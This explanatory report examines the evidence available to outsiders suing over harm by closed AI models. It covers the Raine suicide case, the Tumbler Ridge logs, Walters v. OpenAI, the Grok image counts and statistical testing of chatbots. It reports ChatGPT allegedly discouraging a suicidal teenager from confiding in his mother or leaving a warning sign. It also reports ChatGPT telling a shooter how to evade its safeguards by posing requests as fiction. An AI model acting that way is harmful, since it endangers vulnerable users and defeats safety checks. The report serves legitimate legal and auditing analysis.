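# What evidence outsiders can produce to prove a closed AI model caused harm

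## What has to be proved, and what an outsider can see

Only the developer of a closed AI model can inspect its weights, training data and usage logs. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, and the logs are stored copies of what users typed and what the model answered. Anyone can use OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known product built on such models, but nobody outside the company can look up what its testers found before release or how many other people received the same answer. A person who believes a closed model injured them therefore has to build a case against the party that holds most of the evidence. Much of this litigation is American, and so are the legal rules that follow.

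Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, then searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the *First Amended Complaint* that their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco, he began with schoolwork in September 2024 and by the spring was telling the chatbot about suicide attempts he had mentioned to nobody else. The chatbot sometimes suggested that he seek help. At other times, the parents allege, it discouraged him from confiding in his mother and kept the conversation going.

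So the parents can show the transcript and the death, but OpenAI holds nearly all the other evidence. In their complaint, the Raines allege "upon personal knowledge" only what concerns themselves. They allege the rest "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot vouch for it. They sue ten employees under the name John Doe because they do not know who at the company made the decisions they are suing over. They also allege, but have not yet proved, that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did nothing.

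OpenAI uses the same transcript in its defense. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them.

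Other families start with less evidence. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing her, and her estate says that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, waited three months without information while the security forces examined the boy's devices, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

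### The links in a claim

A claim for harm by an AI model fails unless the claimant proves four things, which lawyers call the elements of the claim: the model produced the behaviour, the behaviour breached a duty or amounted to a defect, the behaviour caused the injury, and the law compensates that kind of injury.

Proving how a chatbot behaved takes more than a transcript, because its behaviour changes with updates. For this reason, K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, advises them to record the model and version, the prompts, the connected tools, the retrieval sources and the safety settings, almost none of which a screenshot captures. Where a model only advises a human, the defendant can also argue that the human made the decision. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes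 a lawsuit by two Black homeowners against the insurer State Farm over the way it handled claims. State Farm admitted to using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools but argued that employees handled the claims at their own discretion.

Breach takes several forms. The Raines plead both negligence, which requires carelessness, and strict product liability, which makes a maker liable for a defective product even if it took care. A design is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, predicts that these claims will depend on evidence of feasible alternative designs. The Raines could point to the outright refusal to discuss self-harm that they allege OpenAI used until May 2024.

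Strict liability applies only to products, however, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Focal News describes the product-or-service question as central to 33 coordinated suits now before one San Francisco judge. The two law firms disagree about what the leading early ruling decided in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old. K&L Gates reads the court as having treated the chatbot app as a product, while Arnold & Porter writes that the question stayed open. The judge's order treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

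A claimant suing for negligence must first show that the company owed a duty. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University on this ground. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

According to Arnold & Porter, plaintiffs must show that a specific feature of the system caused a specific harm. In suicide cases, an expert may testify that the chatbot's validation was a substantial contributing factor. The defence will point to earlier illness, outside stress and the user's own conduct. The Habib family's lawyers therefore stress, in a statement from Tech Justice Law (2026), that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The Raines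 cannot say the same of Adam, whose own messages describe years of suicidal thoughts. Courts also ask separately whether a product can cause such an injury and whether it did so in this person, a distinction they took from drug litigation.

A death counts as an injury. The parents bring a wrongful death claim for their own loss and a survival action, the claim Adam could have brought had he lived. Courts may not count less visible harms as injuries. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a New York federal court dismissed claims over gambling addiction, holding that state law requires a physical injury for a product liability claim. A user who suffered only dependence or delusions would face the same obstacle there.

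In other kinds of claim the links take other shapes.

| Link | Wrongful death | Copyright | Discrimination (disparate impact) | Consumer deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The chatbot gave this person these replies | The developer copied the work in training, or the model reproduces it | A particular tool or practice produced the decisions | The product differs from what the company told buyers |
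| Breach or defect | Defective design, poor warnings or carelessness | The copying infringed the owner's rights; the developer must prove any fair use | A protected group fares worse and the defendant cannot justify the practice | The statement would probably mislead a reasonable consumer on something that matters |
| Causation | The replies were a substantial factor in the death | Matters mainly for the size of actual losses | The practice, and not something else, produced the gap | A private buyer usually has to have relied on the statement |
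| Injury | The family's losses | Lost income, or sums fixed by statute | A lost job, home, loan or benefit | Lost money or property |

Disparate impact means that a practice that appears neutral disadvantages a protected group. The claimant does not have to prove intent but does need figures on many people's outcomes, and a rejected applicant has only their own. Copyright owners start with better evidence because they can compare a model's output with their own text. In a deception case, much of the evidence is the company's own advertising.

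Claimants can use these differences by choosing a claim they can prove from outside. Families did this when they sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool for deciding whether elderly patients should receive care after a hospital stay. The insurer's policy documents, which the patients already had, promised that physicians would make such decisions. The families could therefore claim breach of contract, and Cen and colleagues credit this framing with getting the case past the insurer's defence that the algorithm was only a guide.

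### Where a case can fail

Courts require more proof as a case goes on. At the pleading stage they require no evidence, and the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would make out a claim. Federal courts are stricter than California's. Since two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the alleged facts must make the claim plausible, and bare conclusions do not count. A claim can fail this test when the plaintiff lacks a fact that only the defendant knows. A federal judge dismissed a trade secret suit against OpenAI by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, without letting xAI amend its complaint again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI's amended complaint had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The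 case was not about harm caused by a model, but a person who claims such harm and must allege what the developer knew faces the same problem, with far less money than xAI.

Next comes discovery, when each side can make the other hand over relevant material. The claimant has to show that the material is relevant and that the burden of producing it is proportionate to the needs of the case. Neither test has a percentage threshold. A judge who worries about trade secrets can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

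Then the judge decides which experts may testify. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. If the judge isn't persuaded, the jury never hears that opinion. Jurors can't work out what a chatbot does to a depressed teenager without expert help, so a plaintiff who loses the causation expert will often lose the case. Arnold & Porter expects these cases to be decided mainly by whether experts are admitted and by proof about the individual.

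A court grants summary judgment, a ruling without trial, when no material fact is genuinely in dispute. The judge interprets the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the motion and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for that side. The claimant can no longer rely on allegations, and one with excellent evidence on three links but none on the fourth loses at this stage.

At trial the claimant must persuade the jury that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Some findings require stronger proof. In California, for example, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Because each element is judged separately, a claimant who proves four independent elements to 70% each wins, even though the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. Scholars of evidence call this the conjunction paradox and have argued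 over it for decades. A defendant therefore gains more by pushing one element below 50% than by casting mild doubt on all four.

### Plaintiffs, auditors and regulators

A private plaintiff has to prove every link in the claim about their own injury to a judge and usually a jury, but an auditor doesn't need an injured person at all. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific criteria. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor reports to whoever commissioned the work, to a regulator or to the public. The audit's terms set the standard of proof, and the paper found no widely adopted norms as of January 2024. An auditor can therefore establish that a model fails a test without establishing that the failure hurt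 anybody. A plaintiff who wants to use the result in court has to satisfy the rules on expert evidence.

A regulator has to prove that a company broke a statute. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits against OpenAI that eight state attorneys general announced on October 14, 2026. The suits were filed separately but share the same counsel and long identical passages. In a typical state action for consumer deception, the attorney general must show that the company's statements would probably mislead people. The state generally does not have to find a particular customer who believed the statements and lost money as a result, so it largely avoids the causation problem the Raines face. Regulators can also often demand documents before they sue. If they win, the result may be a penalty or a change in the product rather than compensation for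 a particular family.

### Four kinds of access

How much any of these people can find out depends on their access to the model. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

Black-box access, which every customer has, means only being able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. That is enough to measure, for example, how often the model refers users who mention suicide to a crisis line. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With those probabilities, a tester can estimate how close the model came to refusing instead of answering.

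White-box access lets a tester inspect a model's weights and internal computations, and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning can reveal whether the model's refusals hide a harmful ability. "De facto" white-box access is a halfway arrangement that lets the tester run any analysis on the system but not copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. This material can show, for example, whether the company's own testers reported a problem before launch.

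Black-box testing has limits that matter in court. Testers can bias the result through their choice of questions, and they cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer that knows the test can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The model the public can query today may also not be the one the injured person used, since developers update and withdraw models.

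According to the paper's comparison of the four kinds of access, even full white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the training data or the development process. That takes outside-the-box access, which is more valuable than white-box access in a case like the Raines'. Someone with a perfect copy of the weights could learn a great deal about how the model handles talk of suicide, but could not tell from them whether a manager overruled a safety tester.

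### The circular difficulty

A claimant needs evidence to obtain discovery but can get that evidence only through discovery, which Cen and colleagues call a Catch-22. Suppose a claimant asks for a developer's internal test results, and the developer replies that the claimant has not shown they are relevant and that they are also trade secrets. To show relevance, the claimant would have to know roughly what the results contain. Cen and colleagues call this outcome the "privatization of proof," in which a private party controls the proof and can demand a justification for access while withholding the information needed to provide one.

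The problem remains even when the claimant has good evidence. Cen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a publisher that has saved several outputs in which a model reproduced large parts of its paywalled articles. The developer says that the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic language from similar reporting. The publisher could test that by searching the training data, or by checking whether models released before an article appeared can also produce it, but the developer controls access to both the data and the earlier models.

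It is hard to say how often the circle stops a case. According to the paper, barriers to evidence "frequently" determine whether claims can proceed, but its cases were chosen to illustrate the arguments against access, so they cannot supply a rate for AI lawsuits in general. *Garcia* got past the pleading stage. The circle is probably hardest to break for people who never see an output, like a job applicant who does not know that a model ranked the applications. It is easier to break when the claimant has a transcript, or when an earlier litigant has already forced the release of documents. To make it easier still, reformers have proposed a test for judges to apply to requests for access, and presumptions, which treat a fact as proved until the other side disproves it.

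Outsiders can also use what companies publish. OpenAI publishes guidelines for how its models should behave, so the Raines could date a change in ChatGPT's instructions on suicide to May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of the model Adam used. But the family needs discovery to find out what people inside the company expected the change to do to a user like Adam.

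## Conversation transcripts and other records the injured person holds

Most claimants start with the conversation. A living ChatGPT user can export their conversations as a file from the account settings. In 2025 that file gave the time of each message and a short label for the model that answered. It left out deleted conversations, as well as temporary chats, which ChatGPT never adds to the history. OpenAI normally erases both from its systems within about 30 days, after which the user may be unable to recover them.

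A bereaved family first has to get into the account. The Raines got in by searching Adam's devices, and they allege that without that search nobody would have learned of ChatGPT's part in his death. A phone still logged in shows the whole saved history, but a family may be unable to see anything on a locked phone for months, as the Habib family found.

Screenshots are the weakest of these records. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking one. A screenshot also leaves out earlier messages, which may show that an alarming reply came after the user asked the chatbot to play the villain in a thriller.

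### Proving that the record is genuine

The side that offers a transcript must authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets this test for federal courts, and California's is nearly the same. The test is much easier to meet than the one for expert opinions. A living user can meet it by testifying that the conversation is theirs and explaining how they saved it.

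When the user is dead, someone else has to link the transcript to them. A parent can describe finding the phone, and the messages may contain details only the user would have known. A forensic examiner can copy the device and compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the data. Federal courts accept the examiner's written certificate in place of live testimony.

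Missing parts do not usually make a transcript inadmissible. In *United States v. Tank* (2000), a criminal case, a participant in an internet chat room had saved its conversations and then deleted parts of them, including dates and times, to free up disk space. The federal appeals court for the western states still admitted the logs, holding that the deletions affected how much weight the jury should give them.

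The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true, is a limited obstacle to using these transcripts. The rule covers statements by people, and the same appeals court held in 2015 that it does not cover output a computer program generates by itself. Adam's own messages are a person's statements, but California has exceptions for a dead person's statements about their own state of mind, and both sides in *Raine* need those messages.

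A copy from the developer's servers largely ends any argument about forgery. OpenAI itself gave the court Adam's transcripts, so the parties argue about selective quotation instead. By law, when one side introduces part of a conversation, the other can introduce the rest of what the jury needs to understand it, so a family that quotes the 20 worst messages can expect the jury to read many of the others. The Raines seem willing to accept this. According to a December 2025 update to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), they chose to keep only a selected portion of the transcripts under seal.

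### What the record leaves out

Even a complete and genuine transcript contains only part of what the model received. Before the user's first message, the developer inserts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see and the developer can change at any time. If a chatbot stayed in a conversation about suicide because of an instruction in the system prompt, that instruction is strong evidence about design, but it does not appear in the transcript.

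ChatGPT also has a memory feature, which saves details from one conversation and supplies them to the model in later ones. The amended complaint by Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI turned it on by default, that Adam left it on, and that the saved details included his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". A user can read the saved details in the settings. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on past conversations without saving details the user can see, so an outsider cannot tell which earlier messages influenced a reply from after that date.

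A model's label may not identify the version that produced a reply. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and within days withdrew the update because the new version flattered users too much. Both versions had the same name. A claimant can compare the time of a message with the company's published release notes, but developers also test new versions on only some users, so the date may not establish which version replied.

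The transcript also doesn't include the developer's internal safety flags or any record of the company's response to them. These records matter most for proving what the company knew. A transcript showing that a user told the chatbot about a suicide attempt does not show whether any employee ever saw the message.

### Two readings of Adam Raine's conversations

In thousands of messages, the Raines' lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged two or three of his messages a week for self-harm in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. They say that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and 67% of his conversations touched on mental health.

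The comparison of 213 with 1,275 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chatbot usually writes more than its user does, and a simple count of the word would probably include many of the 100 or more replies that OpenAI says directed Adam to seek help. The rise in flagged messages is better evidence because it compares Adam's own messages across known dates. It suggests that he was getting worse and that software could detect it.

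OpenAI can also argue that many of the flags were weak, since fewer than half of the 377 flagged messages (181) scored above 50% confidence. The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his mother found his body, scored 0% for self-harm risk even though it showed the means he used. That score helps the Raines argue that the safety system was defective, but it weakens any argument that the system alerted the company that night.

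OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so anyone with a transcript can run the messages through it and get scores. Those scores would show what the software can detect, but Adam's parents will need the company's own records to prove their allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged the messages while he was alive.

The family also relies on timing. They allege that on February 12, 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care". Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. This timing fits equally well with the change drawing him in and with a deepening depression that would have led him to write more even under the old rules. One person's history can't show which explanation is right.

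OpenAI's answer draws on the same messages. The company told the court that a "full reading" of the history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death (Carrier Management, 2025). It cites Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and his statements to the chatbot in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). Both points could lead a jury to find other causes.

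The figure of 100 referrals is as hard to interpret without dates as the family's figures are. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. It wrote that ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Referrals spread evenly up to the last night would help OpenAI a good deal, but if most came early, they would look more like the failure OpenAI described. The full transcript can show when the referrals came, which is a good reason for the family to want it read.

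OpenAI's other defence is that Adam misused ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, the company says he broke its rules by using the chatbot without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and getting around its safety measures. The transcript may well prove all of this. But in California a maker must allow for misuse that it could reasonably foresee, and a teenager using a popular chatbot without asking his parents is foreseeable. The argument about bypassing safeguards is stronger, unless the messages show that the chatbot suggested how to do it.

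No jury has yet considered these readings. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen similar ones and set up shared discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

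*Garcia v. Character Technologies* will not provide an answer either, because the company and Google, which Megan Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, exchanged messages with a Character.AI chatbot shortly before he died in February 2024, so her transcript showed a closer connection in time than most. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company called them trade secrets.

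### When the company holds the conversation

The ChatGPT account that Suzanne Adams's estate says led to her death belonged to her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had posted videos of himself scrolling through some of his chats. The estate says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason for withholding the full logs, according to Particle.news' summary *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, which adds that Ars Technica found no clear company policy on a dead user's data. The missing chats could matter a great deal, because the public ones show Soelberg's delusions about his mother and the estate wants to know what ChatGPT told him in the days before he killed her.

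Soelberg's own estate has a separate suit in federal court. Its legal position is different because an executor stands in the dead user's place. Most American states have statutes that generally let an executor obtain the content of messages in a dead person's digital accounts only if that person agreed to disclosure. Legislators wrote these statutes with email and social media in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to chatbots. A user's victim cannot rely on these statutes and depends on discovery.

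Privacy law could also have blocked that route. The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing their contents, with some exceptions. Civil subpoenas are not among those exceptions, so courts have refused to make email and social media companies hand over users' messages. If the Act covered chatbots, a developer could cite it to withhold a user's conversations from anyone that user had injured, unless the user consented to disclosure.

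OpenAI raised the Act in the litigation over Tumbler Ridge, the British Columbia town where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on February 10, 2026. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company in a California federal court. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the killer's ChatGPT conversations sealed. She refused on December 3, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

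Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That leaves open whether the Act could apply to a chatbot, and another developer may argue the point better. The plaintiffs would still have a good reply, because companies covered by the Act typically carry messages between other people, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to the company's own system. The Act also allows disclosure with the addressee's consent, and the addressee here is arguably OpenAI.

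Her other reasons concerned the public's right to see court records. OpenAI needed specific and compelling reasons for secrecy, but it had made a blanket request even though the press had already published many of the messages. The magazine Mother Jones had printed excerpts that autumn from unnamed sources. OpenAI also cited the Canadian police investigation and provincial privacy law, but the police had not asked for sealing and the province opposed it.

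Corley allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested. Conversations containing practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons will stay out of public view while the parties work out terms for sealing them. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. She ordered the rest released on December 8. The plaintiffs already had the material and planned to quote it at length in amended complaints due that day, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). The ruling lets people outside the case, including other claimants, read it too.

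These plaintiffs also have evidence that no transcript could provide of what the company knew. OpenAI says it banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, after which she opened another, and Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In the Florida State University case, by contrast, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The Tumbler Ridge messages may also weaken the misuse defence. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction. If the full record confirms that, OpenAI will find it hard to blame the evasion entirely on her.

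### A false statement that nobody disputed

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows that a claimant with an accurate transcript but little other evidence can lose. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody disputed that ChatGPT had produced the statement or that it was false. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge granted OpenAI summary judgment.

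She found several elements missing, and the absence of any one would have defeated the claim. The first was a defamatory meaning. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and Riehl had good reason not to. ChatGPT had replied that it could not open the link he gave it, OpenAI warned users about errors, and he worked out within about an hour and a half that the story was untrue and never published it.

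Walters also could not prove fault. As a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk, and he had no evidence of either. He couldn't show ordinary carelessness, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, while OpenAI had expert evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. He also conceded that he had lost nothing. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in 2025, has better evidence of loss. It says customers cancelled contracts after reading a false AI-written search summary.

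Walters's transcript, like the Raines', proves what the chatbot wrote, when, and after which warnings. In *Walters*, those warnings helped the defendant. That decision came from a Georgia trial court and binds no other court, and a suicide case has different elements.

### The conversation that did not happen

On causation, jurors will ask what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had refused to discuss suicide. The transcript can't show this directly because it records only the conversation he had. According to the amended complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. That exchange is stronger evidence than any word count because it contains a specific chance of rescue and a reply that worked against it. OpenAI can still argue that he might not have left the sign out, or that his family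 might have missed it. Lawyers will need experts, and probably research on other users, to develop the argument further.

A single transcript also doesn't show how common the behaviour is. ChatGPT can answer the same message differently each time, so a terrible reply might occur one time in ten or one time in a million. The rate matters when a jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits, or decides what the company should have foreseen. Other users' chats would give the best estimate, but the developer holds those. Without them, an outsider can send similar messages to the public model many times and count how often it gives such a reply.

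## Testing the public model: how outputs are sampled and what a sample proves

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, but the developer's lawyers will ask how the tester chose the messages, how many attempts produced no bad reply and who decided what counted as bad. A few replies like the one that allegedly discouraged Adam Raine from confiding in his mother would show only that the chatbot can produce them, and measuring how often it does requires a planned sample.

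### Designing the test

The tester starts by writing the allegation as a hypothesis that the results could contradict. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) describe a general way to do this, using a function, g, that measures how far a system exceeds some limit. The system complies if g is zero or less. If the limit is one discouraging reply in 100, g is the true rate of such replies minus 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the system complies, and the tester rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. American law sets no permitted rate for replies of this kind, so the tester has to choose a limit and defend it.

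Next the tester chooses a population of prompts, meaning all the messages that the result should describe. A tester who lacks the developer's records of what suicidal teenagers type can collect published chats or ask clinicians to write realistic messages. The tester then samples from that collection at random, so that nobody can pick the messages most likely to draw harmful replies. The sample also needs long conversations, because OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in them. If the tester has the full transcript of a conversation with a disputed reply, they can resend everything before that reply and collect many new ones.

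The tester also has to keep the model version and settings the same across samples. Developers sell access through an API, which lets software send prompts directly and often lets the customer request a dated version of a model. For some models, the customer can also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The tester records the version, the temperature, the date and any system prompt.

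A chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt, so testers send each prompt many times. Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND did this in 2025 with 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk. They asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times and collected 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that the clinicians had rated as very high risk.

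Those 9,000 replies are good evidence about 30 questions, but weaker evidence about any others. To estimate how many independent replies a sample is equivalent to, statisticians divide the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ measures, usually from 0 to 1, how alike the replies to one prompt are. If a tester sends 100 prompts ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 replies are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. Adding prompts usually helps more than repeating them.

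People grade the replies under written rules that the tester fixed beforehand. The graders should not know which product or version produced a reply, or which answer would help the side paying them. Two graders can mark the same replies independently, and the tester can report how often they agreed. An AI model can grade far more replies than people can, but then people need to check a random sample of its grades.

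### What the count proves

Suppose the tester sends n independent prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

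By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies. Such a failure could still matter. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them received only one reply a week, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean ten or more failed replies a week on average.

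A tester who finds failures reports a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. Three failures in 1,000 trials give an observed rate of 0.3% and an interval from about 0.06% to 0.87%. The claimant can say with some confidence that the rate is above one in 2,000, and the developer can say it is below one in 100.

None of these percentages is the probability that the claimant is right. If a result is significant at the 5% level, a compliant system would produce results at least that bad no more than 5% of the time. A civil jury also weighs all the other evidence. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who runs 20 independent checks at that level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" failure, even if the system is compliant on all of them. Cen and Alur list this among the unsolved problems of their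 approach, because auditors often don't know in advance how many tests they will run.

A federal court in California has had to do this kind of arithmetic in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. Music publishers are suing over song lyrics in the output of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and they wanted a sample of real users' prompts and Claude's replies. Both sides accepted an expected rate of six relevant exchanges per 100,000 but disagreed about the margin of error. For something this rare, the margin of error as a share of the estimated rate is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of relevant exchanges found.

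Anthropic proposed a margin of error of 25%, which would take about a million records. The publishers wanted 5% and proposed a sample of 24.5 million. In her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen chose about 11.3%, which meant 5 million records and about 300 expected hits. She split the sample equally between the four weeks before the lawsuit and the five months after it. Each half should therefore contain about 150 hits, so anyone comparing the two periods would have a margin of about 16% for each.

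### Three million images from Grok

Outsiders rarely get to sample what a chatbot produces for its real users. They could with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because its account on the social network X posts images publicly. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days.

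It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Extrapolating from the sample gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 such images.

The sampling error is small. The 95% interval for the larger figure is about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The interval for images of children is proportionally wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate is based on only 101 cases.

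Classification errors could matter more. CCDH used an AI tool to sort the images, and if the tool was off by one percentage point overall, the total would change by about 46,000, more than the sampling error in either direction. The estimate for children is even more sensitive to such errors. If the tool wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images, it would add about 50 to the count, half the number found, so that figure's reliability depends on how carefully people checked the flagged images.

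The definition of "sexualised" matters most. CCDH counted images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, so some of the 3 million would show ordinary beachwear. The New York Times made its own estimate using one AI model to find images of women and another to classify whether they were sexual. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 41% of posts probably contained sexualised imagery of women.

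The Times analysed 525,000 images, so chance cannot explain the gap between 41% and 65%. CCDH also counted men and children, and the Times described its own estimate as conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. That comes to about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's 41%, although AI Forensics used yet another definition.

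These figures are strong evidence of scale. Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Conger and colleagues report that the number fell significantly after X limited image creation to some paying users. This suggests that the company could have reduced the harm earlier.

A woman suing over an altered photograph of herself would still need that image and the prompt that produced it. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok generated from scratch. The estimate also leaves out images that users made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

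### Provoked failures and ordinary use

xAI could hardly complain that CCDH had provoked the images, because X's users had requested them. Developers do raise that objection when a claimant writes the prompts. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word, which engineers call regurgitation. OpenAI replied that this was a "rare bug" and that the Times might have "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts", Fortune (2024) reported. In OpenAI's own post, the company wrote that the newspaper seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles.

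A lawyer for the Times, Ian Crosby, answered that OpenAI had conceded using the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT. Both sides could be right. A provoked output is good evidence that the model retained an article, largely regardless of how hard the tester pushed, provided that the tester counts only text that was not in the prompt. But it is poor evidence that readers use ChatGPT instead of buying a subscription. For that, the Times needs to know what readers ordinarily ask and receive.

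Similarly, in a claim about suicide, a tester who gets harmful advice by presenting the request as fiction has shown that the safeguards are easy to get around. That helps a claimant who can also show that users foreseeably do the same, but it doesn't show how often the model gives such advice to users who simply describe how they feel. A tester can run ordinary and adversarial prompts as separate experiments and report the rate of harmful advice for each.

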